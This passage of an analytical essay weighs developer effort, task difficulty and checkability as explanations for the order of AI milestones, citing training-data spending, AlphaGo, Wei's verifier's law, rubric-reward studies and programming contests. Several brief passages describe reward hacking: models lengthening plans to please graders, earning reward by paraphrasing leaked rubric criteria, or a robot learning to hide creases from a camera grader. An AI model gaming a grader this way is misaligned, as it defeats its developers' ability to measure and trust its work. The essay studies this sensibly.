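Companies also pay for experts' answers and judgements. Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI developers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it, or roughly $560 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. These figures come from financial documents seen by Weinberg and Hornstein and reported in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Contractors reportedly receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20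 Bn*. Beren Millidge estimates in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that two of Mercor's competitors, Scale AI and Surge AI, each have revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it comes from large AI developers.

However, OpenAI expected to spend $500 million on acquiring training data in one year and less after that, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. Suppliers' revenue also excludes the work developers do themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers were bringing substantially more of it in-house, which avoids suppliers' margins and keeps training priorities secret.

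These sums are small beside spending on compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI spent more than $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). The comparison can't settle whether general training accounts for most of the progress, though someone who doubts the importance of targeting could read it that way. The compute a model uses while practising spreadsheet tasks is also effort aimed at spreadsheets, and these totals don't separate it out.

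Spending a little on data can also matter a great deal if it determines what a model learns from its training compute. Millidge argues that benchmark gains come partly from companies paying experts billions of dollars to write questions and answers "targeting these precise capabilities". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that better data accounts for most of the progress usually credited to algorithms. But better data need not target particular capabilities. Removing junk from web text can improve a model at almost everything, which the toy model represents as a rise in general capability, G.

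The evidence on domains fits the effort view more directly. OpenAI trained o1, the model that began the current wave of reinforcement learning, on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. Training environments for those subjects are still the most plentiful. Barber and Denain found that demand was growing quickly for environments covering office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides. Programming remained a large market, but one interviewee thought mathematics might be shrinking, and a founder said mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other capabilities.

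Another founder attributed the growth in office work to labs favouring tasks that are both valuable and quantifiable. Commercial incentives explain the preference for valuable tasks. The preference for quantifiable ones suggests that developers also avoid valuable work they can't grade, so the remark doesn't show that they could have chosen any skill they liked. Most of the interviewees also sell environments or work with them, so they may overrate what environments achieve.

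### Evidence that skills compete for attention

The choice of target can set the order only if developers can't pursue everything at once. A company with unlimited researchers, compute and time would target every task, and difficulty alone would decide which it achieved first. Real developers face limits even though training tasks cost little. The people who told Barber and Denain about producing these tasks said that the hard part was managing experts and checking their work. A developer must also combine all the training into one model that people will want to use.

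OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described such a trade-off at a meeting with developers in January 2026. An audience member asked about complaints that the writing of the company's recent GPT-5.2 model was "unwieldy" and "hard to read". Altman replied that OpenAI had "screwed that up", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI screwed up the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2*. He explained that the company had decided to put "most of our effort in 5.2" into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* reports the same explanation.

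Altman's remark is better evidence than a pattern in benchmark scores, because he knows how OpenAI divides its effort and was admitting a fault. Still, a chief executive may prefer saying that his company neglected a skill to saying that it tried and failed. He gave no measurements, and good writing is hard to grade, so the same effort might have improved writing less than code. Users were comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-4.5, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, and two models can differ in many ways besides how much developers worked on their writing.

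Some evidence suggests that the effort paid off in programming. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* quotes the head of Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, who called the model the biggest leap since GPT-5 in agentic coding, in which a model plans, writes and tests code over many steps. OpenAI chose which testers to quote, but Willison (2026), an independent developer, similarly wrote that GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had crossed a line beyond which many harder programming problems became solvable. One would expect the two companies' models to improve together if both companies had targeted programming, but also if both models had become more capable in general.

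### AlphaGo and the resources behind it

In October 2015, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 at Go, a board game that many researchers had expected computers to need another decade to master. In March 2016, just before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, Miles Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that people should adjust for hardware, data and effort before deciding how much progress the win over Fan represented.

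AlphaGo's largest version ran on 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary processors, far more than any earlier Go program was known to use. A version with one graphics processor and 48 ordinary ones was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, two of the best earlier programs. Hardware alone moved AlphaGo from a rating of about 2,200 to well over 3,000 on the Elo scale, which converts differences in rating into expected results. A lead of 800 points means an expected score of

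1 / (1 + 10^(−800/400)) ≈ 0.99

or about 99 wins in 100 games, if there are no draws. Brundage describes the gap as the difference between amateur and professional play.

DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, including researchers who knew Go and computer Go well, while a strong rival program at Facebook had a team of one or two. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on a large collection of games from an online server. Brundage concluded that researchers should track several records for each task, such as the best performance by a small team with modest hardware and the best by a large team with a lot of hardware. A sudden jump from the first record to the second may reflect a decision to spend more, with little improvement in the methods.

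Brundage also reports that game-AI experts who met about a year earlier generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another organisation could speed up progress in Go. Supporting the effort view requires advance predictions like this one, but he reports it second-hand and after the event.

The same essay contains evidence that the effect was modest. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would surpass people in four years, which Brundage judged to be one year off. Small teams had produced that trend, so programs might have surpassed people at about the same time without DeepMind. Brundage suggests that DeepMind's win came perhaps a few years earlier than previous programs' results implied. He also thinks that the same algorithms probably couldn't have reached superhuman play 10 or 20 years earlier, because the hardware didn't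 exist. Effort on that scale could therefore reorder milestones that were only a few years apart.

### Patel's argument about skills built one at a time

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) observes that companies are building skills into language models one after another, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every piece of software before they start a job, because they can learn as they work.

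He argues that if models will soon be able to learn on the job as people do, there is little reason to build in these skills beforehand. If they won't, he argues, we are not close to artificial general intelligence, which he defines roughly as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Since companies are paying to build the skills in, he infers that they expect models to keep generalising poorly.

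Robotics is his clearest example. With very little training, a person can operate today's robots remotely and do useful work, so the hardware is already good enough for some jobs. He thinks robots lack a learning algorithm as good as a person's. Developers make up for this by collecting data on washing dishes and folding laundry in a thousand different homes.

Patel also describes a dinner conversation in which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and "we could easily train for that." The task may be within reach of current methods and have not been automated because nobody has trained a model for it. Patel argues that jobs contain hundreds of such tasks, which differ between workplaces and from day to day, so building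 a separate training programme for each would not be worth the cost.

Some people reply that companies need this kind of training only to create an automated AI researcher, which could then discover how to make models learn as people do. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has defeated researchers for decades. He adds that a company with that plan wouldn't need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides.

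That last inference is weak, because a company that expected to automate research within three years would still want revenue in the meantime, and office skills bring in customers. Patel considers a different objection, that it is more efficient to teach a skill once during training than to have each copy learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but not for knowledge specific to one employer, which makes up much of most jobs. The dilemma also leaves out intermediate cases, in which models learn new skills from fewer and fewer examples and companies gradually need less targeted training.

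Even so, Patel's argument is relevant to the effort view, which assumes that training a model on one skill does little to improve its others. If models generalise as poorly as he believes, each skill needs its own training, and the order in which companies train the skills largely determines the order of milestones. He expects it to be another 5 to 10 years before models can learn on the job as well as humans do, so companies' choices about what to train could matter for a long time.

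### Demand or knowledge: an older dispute

Economists debated a similar question about inventions in general. In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), Jacob Schmookler argued that demand steers invention because inventors work on what they expect to sell. He compared patents for industrial equipment with what industries spent on it. Patents for railway equipment rose and fell with railway investment, usually after a delay, and industries that invested more in equipment had more patents for it.

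Nathan Rosenberg replied in *Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974) that demand can't explain the timing of inventions by itself. People had wanted cures for infectious diseases for centuries, but medicine made little progress against them until scientists understood bacteria. The state of knowledge, not demand, determines how much each invention would cost, and for some no amount of money is enough. Rosenberg accepted that demand influences which affordable inventions people pursue.

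The growth in environments for office work resembles Schmookler's evidence and has a similar limitation. Patents show what inventors were working on, and spending shows what AI developers are working on, but neither shows that the same effort would have solved a neglected problem. Altman's remark also fits Schmookler's view, because it describes a company choosing between two skills that it believed it could improve. Household robots look more like Rosenberg's diseases, since people have wanted them for a long time and nobody has yet built a reliable one despite the money spent.

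Other evidence points to both effort and difficulty. AlphaGo needed hardware that didn't exist in the 1990s, as Rosenberg would expect, but DeepMind's decision to assemble a large team may have determined which year it won. Similarly, developers choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, but they get no training signal from a task that the model never solves. Schmookler could therefore be right about the order among tasks that current methods can handle, and Rosenberg could be right about when methods become able to handle each task.

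### What the view predicts

If effort sets the order, AI should succeed at a neglected task soon after developers target it. This prediction needs a budget and a deadline. Otherwise, a defender of the view can explain every failure by saying that nobody tried hard enough. For example, one could predict that a $20 million programme will bring a language model to professional standard at a specified office task within a year. The delay between starting work and succeeding should also be similar across many tasks. If developers start on one task in 2024 and another in 2026, the second success should come about two years after the first. If difficulty dominates, the delays should vary widely, and developers may well succeed first at the task they started later.

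Developers tend to choose targets they expect to hit, so the date they start working on a skill is informative only when something else set it, such as a customer's request or a new prize. Comparing companies also helps. If effort sets the order, then between two companies whose models are about equally capable overall, the one that targets a skill first should reach the milestone first. A skill should also stall when a company shifts attention away from it, as GPT-5.2's writing apparently did.

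The view also predicts that tasks nobody targets will lag, even ones that look easy. A language model that wins programming contests should remain mediocre at an equally learnable office task until somebody trains it on that task. But if training on code also made models much better at drafting contracts, contract drafting would advance without anyone targeting it.

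## The view that checkable answers decide both effort and success

The third view is that easy checking explains both effort and success. On this view, contests attracted developers because they came with answer keys and test suites, and their effort succeeded because they could use those keys and tests in training.

The best-known statement of the view is Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay from July 2025. Wei, who trains language models with reinforcement learning, starts from the fact that some answers are much easier to check than to find. A Sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some claims are harder to check than to make. Anyone can invent a diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

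Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

### Five properties of a checkable task

One of the five properties that Wei says make training easier is objective truth, meaning everyone agrees on what a good answer is. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains why disagreement causes trouble. Suppose two people type the same request for a summary, but one wants a paragraph and the other wants a page. A verifier given only the request and the summary must return the same verdict for both people, so it will be wrong for one of them. A verifier can work when many answers are acceptable, but not when the standard depends on information it doesn't have.

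Fast checking lets a model learn from more attempts in the same time. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models learned to disprove mathematical claims by finding counterexamples, and the median check took 132 milliseconds. At that speed, a single process could check about 27,000 answers an hour. A developer can check many more by running copies of a test suite on thousands of machines, which isn't possible with a human expert.

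Low noise means the verdict closely follows the quality of the answer. Verifier errors do the most damage on hard tasks, where correct attempts are rare. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, and the verifier accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 20 correct answers and 49 wrong ones, so 71% of the answers that training reinforces are wrong. If the model solved the problem half the time, about 5% of the reinforced answers would be wrong.

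The last property is graded reward, which means the verifier can rank answers as well as accept or reject them. When every attempt fails, a model learns nothing from a pass-or-fail verifier, but a graded one can still score a program that passed nine tests out of ten above one that passed none. Wei concedes that most benchmarks lack this property but points out that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples gives a continuous score. That average measures a model's progress well, but it doesn't help the model learn from a problem it always fails.

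The table scores four tasks on these properties, where 0 means absent, 1 partly present and 2 fully present. The scores are the author's judgements, not Wei's. The author assumed that the programming problem comes with a full test suite, people mark the proof, and the laundry is a mixed load of clothes.

| Task | Objective truth | Fast checking | Checking at scale | Low noise | Graded reward | Total |
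|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest problem | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Olympiad proof in ordinary prose | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Folding laundry | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Choosing a research direction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The totals are rough, since the five properties may not matter equally. The tie between the olympiad and laundry folding is a problem for Wei's view, because AI systems have reached gold-medal level at the olympiad while robots still can't reliably fold a mixed load. One reason for the tie is that his properties cover how easily a result can be checked but not how much time and work each attempt takes. A person can judge a folded shirt at a glance, but a robot takes much longer to fold it, and someone has to crumple it again before the next try.

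### Karpathy's version

In *Verifiability* (November 2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy argues that traditional software automates tasks that programmers can specify as exact rules, such as bookkeeping, whereas neural networks automate tasks that people can verify. In his account, success depends on how well an AI system can practise a task. The practice environment must be resettable, so that the system can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts, which is difficult with laundry because it is slow to repeat and hard to reset; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each attempt.

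Skills without such an environment have to come from generalisation or from imitation, which Karpathy considers weaker. He therefore expects creative work, strategic work, and tasks that depend on context and common sense to lag behind mathematics and code.

By April 2026, he had added a second condition, that labs care about the task. In a conversation published in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, he said that the uneven abilities of language models reflect some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". He thinks labs have left out many checkable tasks because those tasks have less commercial value.

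Karpathy's example is chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. He credits a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI decided to add to the training text, though some people put the improvement down to general progress. If he is right, the example counts against the view that checkability alone decides success, because chess was equally checkable for both models and the improvement came from a developer's choice.

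### How developers make verifiers

Developers can make many tasks easier to check. In Wei's examples, an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a test suite lets someone check code without reading it. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, separates problems that are checkable in themselves from problems that are checkable only with privileged information, such as an answer key. An answer key exists only for problems that somebody has already solved, so a model trained with one must transfer what it learned to new problems.

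A verifier that needs no answer key can be used on unsolved problems. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* includes 2,318 training problems with a working verifier but no confirmed correct answer. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, uses verifiers of this kind to search for solutions to open problems. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons. In such searches, AlphaEvolve only has to solve one valuable problem and doesn't need to generalise to others.

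Test suites and formal proof checkers work without a known answer too, but someone has to state precisely what counts as correct. A proof checker mechanically confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones, if the proof is written in a language the checker can read. Tests depend more on judgement. Keles, a blogger whose work Wei recommends, doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system.

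*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes extending the formal approach to law, a field where *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggested that AI may lack a verifier. Language models would translate legal rules into a formal language, and a small program would check the reasoning. The proposal covers whether each deduction is sound and each citation has a basis, but people would still have to judge vague standards, such as what counts as "reasonable".

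For tasks that nobody can formalise, developers use rubrics, which are lists of marking criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that they also help where exact answers exist, because checking the final answer can't detect bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

Building an accurate grader takes skill as well as money. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a language-model grader for agents that carry out tasks on a computer. It agreed with people as often as people agreed with one another, and it almost never accepted a failed attempt. Of two earlier graders, one accepted at least 45% of failed attempts and the other at least 22%. Giving the earlier graders the same model as the new one helped only modestly, so most of the improvement came from the new grader's design. An AI agent asked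 to build such a grader reached 70% of the experts' quality in 5% of the time, but it struggled to find the design decisions that mattered most.

A grader that is accurate enough to measure a model may still be open to reward hacking when developers train on its scores. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends searching for attempts that a verifier wrongly accepts. It reports that robotics researchers have yet to do this for learned verifiers, which are trained from data. A camera-based grader for folded shirts could therefore look accurate in tests and then teach a robot to hide the creases.

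### Two experiments with rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether rubrics could replace exact checking in medicine and science. They started with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and about 20,000 questions in each field. Stronger models read a reference answer to each question and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. For a question about treating acidosis, for example, the rubric required the right formula, a safe dose and an explanation of why doctors correct the condition only partly at first.

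The model then wrote 16 answers to each question, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded them. In one version, the reward was

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the weight of that criterion. An exact check is the special case with a single criterion. In the version that worked best, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10.

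The main baseline was a grader that scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Rubrics gave a relative improvement over it of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the improvement was up to 7%.

A smaller comparison on HealthBench varied the training signal:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
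|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Grader with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The field and the starting model stayed the same, so the differences are good evidence that the quality of the checking matters. They also show that good checking depended on someone having already produced good answers, since model-written rubrics made without reference answers barely beat a grader that had them. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the HealthBench test, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce what that grader scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is less open to this objection because its questions have fixed answers.

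Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, tried a task that is much harder to check, writing a research plan. Testing a plan by carrying it out would be slow and expensive, and in medicine it could be unethical. They used a language model to extract research goals from published papers and, for each goal, ten criteria that a good plan should meet. The machine-learning portion had 6,872 goals for training.

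A frozen copy of the original model then graded the plans. Only the grader had the criteria, which made grading easier than planning. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed all seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. In early trials, the plans became much longer, because longer plans are more likely to touch on every criterion and language-model graders tend to give them higher scores. Goel and colleagues therefore penalised plans over a strict length limit.

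Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours judging the results. They preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the extracted criteria. On medical papers and recent preprints, where other language models did the judging, the trained model's plans scored 12% to 22% higher in relative terms. But nobody carried out the plans, so the experiment shows that training can produce plans experts prefer, but not whether those plans would succeed.

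Rubrics taken from papers can also let a model earn the reward by paraphrasing the question, if the question and the criteria come from the same passage. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found this leakage in 11.9% to 34.1% of criteria in existing datasets. It cut the figure to 3.7% by taking the question from a paper's aims and background and the criteria from its methods and experiments. In three-way comparisons, models trained on its data won 58.1% of the time, against 28.2% for models trained on a rival dataset with the same method.

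Given these experiments, the boundary between checkable and uncheckable tasks looks less fixed than a "law" would imply. Karpathy now says almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, even writing, if a panel of language models acts as the judge. OpenAI has claimed something similar about its models' progress on hard-to-verify olympiad proofs.

### Problems with the evidence

Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. This record is a biased sample because, as he notes, a benchmark that lacked the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Suppose AI systems can do 60 of 100 checkable tasks and 60 of 100 uncheckable ones. If people build benchmarks only from the checkable tasks, every solved benchmark will be checkable, even though checkability made no difference to what the systems could do.

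Benchmarks also attract effort, as Sutskever's remark about evaluations suggests. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy adds that labs can easily train for them because they are verifiable almost by construction. A solved benchmark may therefore show that targeted training works on its kind of question without showing that the wider skill was easy to learn.

Language models acquired some hard-to-check skills early. In an essay on benchmarks, part of the collection that opens with *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei recalls that models became good at summarisation and translation faster than researchers could develop good tests for those skills. The models had learned much of this from pretraining. A defender of the law could reply that pretraining is itself checkable, since the next word of the text is the correct answer. That would reconcile the law with these examples, but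 people have written about almost everything, and if all of it counts as checkable, the law can't be used to predict which skills will come first.

Other tasks are checkable but unsolved. Angry Birds keeps score automatically, runs on a computer and allows endless attempts, yet AI had still not met that milestone when Levermore checked. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* mentions thousands of problems that computer scientists have proved to be NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to one of these, but there are strong mathematical reasons to think that no method can solve every large case quickly.

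Wei's law covers only tasks that are possible to solve, so a defender can exclude the NP-complete problems, but the same argument could excuse any task that AI hasn't solved. Wei also says, in a later version of the essay, that the rule doesn't predict how long AI will take to solve a problem. He does expect AI to solve solvable problems with all five properties within a few years, and Angry Birds is a fair test of that prediction.

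Other features of tasks could produce the same order. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner lists ease of checking as one of several reasons for uneven progress. Others include whether a model can be given the context it needs, whether anyone is trying to make it fail, and whether the work is physical. A colleague of hers manages research finances at a university, using clumsy websites, outdated guidance and knowledge of whom to call. Checking whether a payment went through would often be easy, but putting everything the job requires into a prompt would be hard. In programming, results are easy to check and context is easy to supply, so its early success can't show which mattered more.

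### Is checkability a kind of difficulty or a kind of effort?

How easily answers can be checked depends partly on the task itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) had language models judge proposed solutions and found that checking was easier relative to solving for some tasks, including Sudoku, than for others. For Sudoku, the reason is mathematical, so spending cannot change it. The rest depends on the answer keys, tests and rubrics that people produce, and producing them counts as effort.

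Checkable answers affect both effort and success mainly because developers now rely on verifiers to train models. A task without a verifier is difficult for current methods but need not be intrinsically difficult. If somebody invented a method that learned from a few examples as well as people do, the lack of a verifier would matter much less, and the order of later milestones could change.

In the toy model, which of the other two views is right depends on how much a verifier costs to build. Suppose that tasks A and B both have a difficulty of 45, general capability rises 10 points a year, and developers spend enough on training for each task to add another 10 points a year. B has a good verifier, which lets targeted training add up to 20 points in total, while A has a poor one, which limits the gain to 5. AI can then do B after 2.5 years and A after 4. If developers could cheaply build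 a verifier for A as good as B's, AI could do A after 2.5 years too, and the delay would have been the developers' choice, as in the effort view. If nobody could build one at a reasonable price, A would be harder for current methods, as in the difficulty view.

Researchers could separate the three views by looking for tasks where checking and effort come apart:

- If a checkable task that developers neglect stays unsolved, and then falls soon after they target it, effort was the missing ingredient.
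- If developers spend heavily on a task with no good verifier and make little progress, but progress speeds up once they have one, checkability was the constraint.
- If a task has a good verifier and heavy spending and still resists, the cause is some other kind of difficulty.

Gunjal and colleagues' comparison is a small version of the second test, since better checking raised the score of the same model in the same field. But it used a 7-billion-parameter model and a benchmark that was itself a set of rubrics, so it can't show how far checking explains the order of major milestones. Tasks that had verifiers long before AI systems could do them provide better evidence on that question. Programming contests had automatic judges for years before language models could write a working program, so the verifier alone doesn't explain when the milestone came.

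## Competitive programming: what training aimed at contests bought

Programming contests are good for comparing targeted training with general progress because developers have published scores for the same model before and after they prepared it for contests. Most of these scores come from Codeforces, a website that holds contests all year and rates each competitor, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the yearly contest for the world's strongest school-age programmers. The IOI has six problems worth 100 points each, with partial credit for subtasks. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and a judging program runs each one on hidden tests.

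### AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2

AlphaCode was the first AI system to do about as well as a typical human contestant. Google DeepMind (2022) pretrained it on public code, then fine-tuned it on a small set of contest problems. For each new problem, AlphaCode generated a very large number of programs and filtered out those that failed.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) kept this approach but started from a stronger model, Gemini Pro, and fine-tuned it on about 15,000 problems with 30 million human solutions. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 Codeforces problems, against 25% for AlphaCode. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 would beat 85% of entrants, up from 46% for AlphaCode. It needed only about 100 programs per problem to match AlphaCode's result with a million. Because the base model and the contest data both improved, these results can't show how much each contributed.

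General-purpose models did badly at contests in 2023, so specialisation gave AlphaCode 2 a clear lead. That lead lasted about a year. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's general-purpose o1 model had reached the 89th percentile on Codeforces. This is only roughly comparable with AlphaCode 2's percentile, since OpenAI used harder contests and compared o1 with a different group of people.

### From GPT-4o to o3

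OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports Codeforces ratings for several systems. OpenAI simulated 12 contests that took place after the models' training data ended.

| System | What changed | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point, with no training in long reasoning | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 1258 | 62nd |
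| o1 | More reinforcement learning | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | Extra reinforcement learning on programming problems | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with a simple filter | Discards programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with the full selection strategy | Tests, groups and ranks programs before submitting | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | Further reinforcement learning, with no hand-built contest strategy | 2724 | 99.8th |

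To make o1-ioi, OpenAI continued training o1 with an emphasis on hard programming problems, C++ and the IOI's submission format. This training raised its Codeforces rating by 134 points. Codeforces ratings work much like Elo ratings, so the gain was enough to finish above o1 in about 68% of contests. The selection strategy, which chose among the programs the model had written, added another 407 points. Training therefore accounted for about a quarter of the total gain from contest-specific work.

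The step from GPT-4o to o1 added 865 points, more than both of those gains combined. General progress doesn't account for all of it, because OpenAI already used programming problems in o1's reinforcement learning.

The same uncertainty affects o3, which beat the full o1-ioi system by 510 points. OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning can replace hand-designed strategies, but did not say how much of o3's further training was on code. If most of it was, o3 is mainly evidence for targeted training on a larger scale, but if little was, o3 is evidence that general training overtook the specialised system.

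OpenAI's o3 reached 2724 with the help of a good ranking system, so the rating measures the two together. OpenAI generated 1,162 programs for each problem, ranked them with a learned scoring model and allowed ten submissions. On one problem, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random picks would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the ranking found one. OpenAI's problem-by-problem results include 11 solved problems on which ten random picks would have had less than an even chance of including a correct program. Random picking would have solved about two of the 11.

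### How o1-ioi chose its submissions

The limit of 50 submissions matters because a model can write thousands of programs in the time a person writes a few. OpenAI's selection strategy for the IOI narrowed them down as follows:

1. OpenAI split each problem into its subtasks and gave the model a separate version of the problem for each one.
2. The model generated 10,000 programs per subtask.
3. The model also wrote small programs that produce random test inputs and others that check whether an input obeys the problem's rules. The system kept 256 inputs that at least 75% of the checkers had accepted.
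4. The system ran every candidate program on these inputs and grouped the programs whose outputs all matched. Programs in the same group are probably right or wrong together, so submitting many of them would waste attempts.
5. The system scored each program using a learned estimate of its quality, its errors on the generated inputs and its failures on the public tests. A group's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for each one already submitted. OpenAI tuned the penalties by simulating earlier IOIs.
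6. The system submitted the best program from the best group, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest. When it had solved an easier subtask, it rejected any program for a harder one that gave different answers on the easier cases.

At IOI 2024, o1-ioi had the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the human contestants. It scored 213 points, at the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 of its generated programs at random for each problem would have scored 156 on average, so its strategy for choosing submissions added 57 points.

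OpenAI then removed the submission limit and submitted 10,000 programs per problem without selecting among them. The score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The model could already write programs good enough for a gold medal, but the selection strategy could not reliably find them. With 10,000 submissions, the official judge identified them instead. Access to a perfect verifier added 149 points without any change to the model, which supports the view that checkable answers matter.

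OpenAI later tested o3 on the same six problems with a much simpler method. It generated 1,024 programs for each whole problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most test-time compute to generate. o3 scored 395.64. During training, it had learned to write a slow program that was easy to get right and compare its answers with those of a faster program, which covers part of what steps 3 and 4 did. OpenAI ran this test after the contest, using a later version of o3 than the one it had rated on Codeforces, but it checked that the problems were absent from the training data.

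### General models at the 2025 contests

OpenAI used several general-purpose reasoning models for IOI 2025 and trained none specially for the contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). One of them was the model behind its gold-medal score in mathematics that summer. Another model and a simple rule chose which programs to submit. The system finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants. That put it at the 98th percentile, up from the 49th for o1-ioi a year earlier.

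OpenAI took a similar approach to the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where university teams have five hours to solve 12 problems. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the company had not trained any model specifically for the ICPC. Its models solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. GPT-5, which was already on sale, produced correct answers to 11, although an experimental model chose which of its answers to submit. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. Google DeepMind (2025) noted that some of Google's paying customers could already use a lightweight version of that model.

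These results show that a developer no longer needed a separate contest model to reach gold. The general-purpose models may still have been trained on contest problems. Rohaninejad's statement would be true even if their training data included thousands of old ones.

Test-time compute alone could also make up for the lack of a model trained for contests. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), by Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, reports a gold-medal score at IOI 2025 for gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from the subtasks in turn. The method was specific to contests but required no further training.

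### What each part of NVIDIA's pipeline added

OpenAI changed several things between systems, so its gains are hard to attribute to any one change. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) measured each part of a contest pipeline at NVIDIA separately. They collected 22,000 problems from two decades of competitions and online platforms, and removed any that appeared in their tests. They then trained a small model, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, and a large one, which uses 55 billion of its 550 billion.

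In fine-tuning, the NVIDIA models learned to imitate solutions with full reasoning written by another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The small model trained three times on 1.2 million of these solutions, and the large one once on about 478,000. Only the small model went through reinforcement learning, in which a program earned a reward of 1 for full marks and 0 otherwise.

At test time, both models used GenCorrect. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system submits ten different ones. The judge returns a score for each subtask. The next round's prompt includes these scores and three earlier programs, so the model can keep what worked and try to fix the rest. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions.

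| Stage | Small model, IOI 2025 points | Large model, IOI 2025 points |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, before contest training | 130 | 273 |
| One attempt, after fine-tuning | 280 | 304 |
| One attempt, after reinforcement learning | 291 | Not tried |
| GenCorrect with 50 submissions | 468 | 502 |

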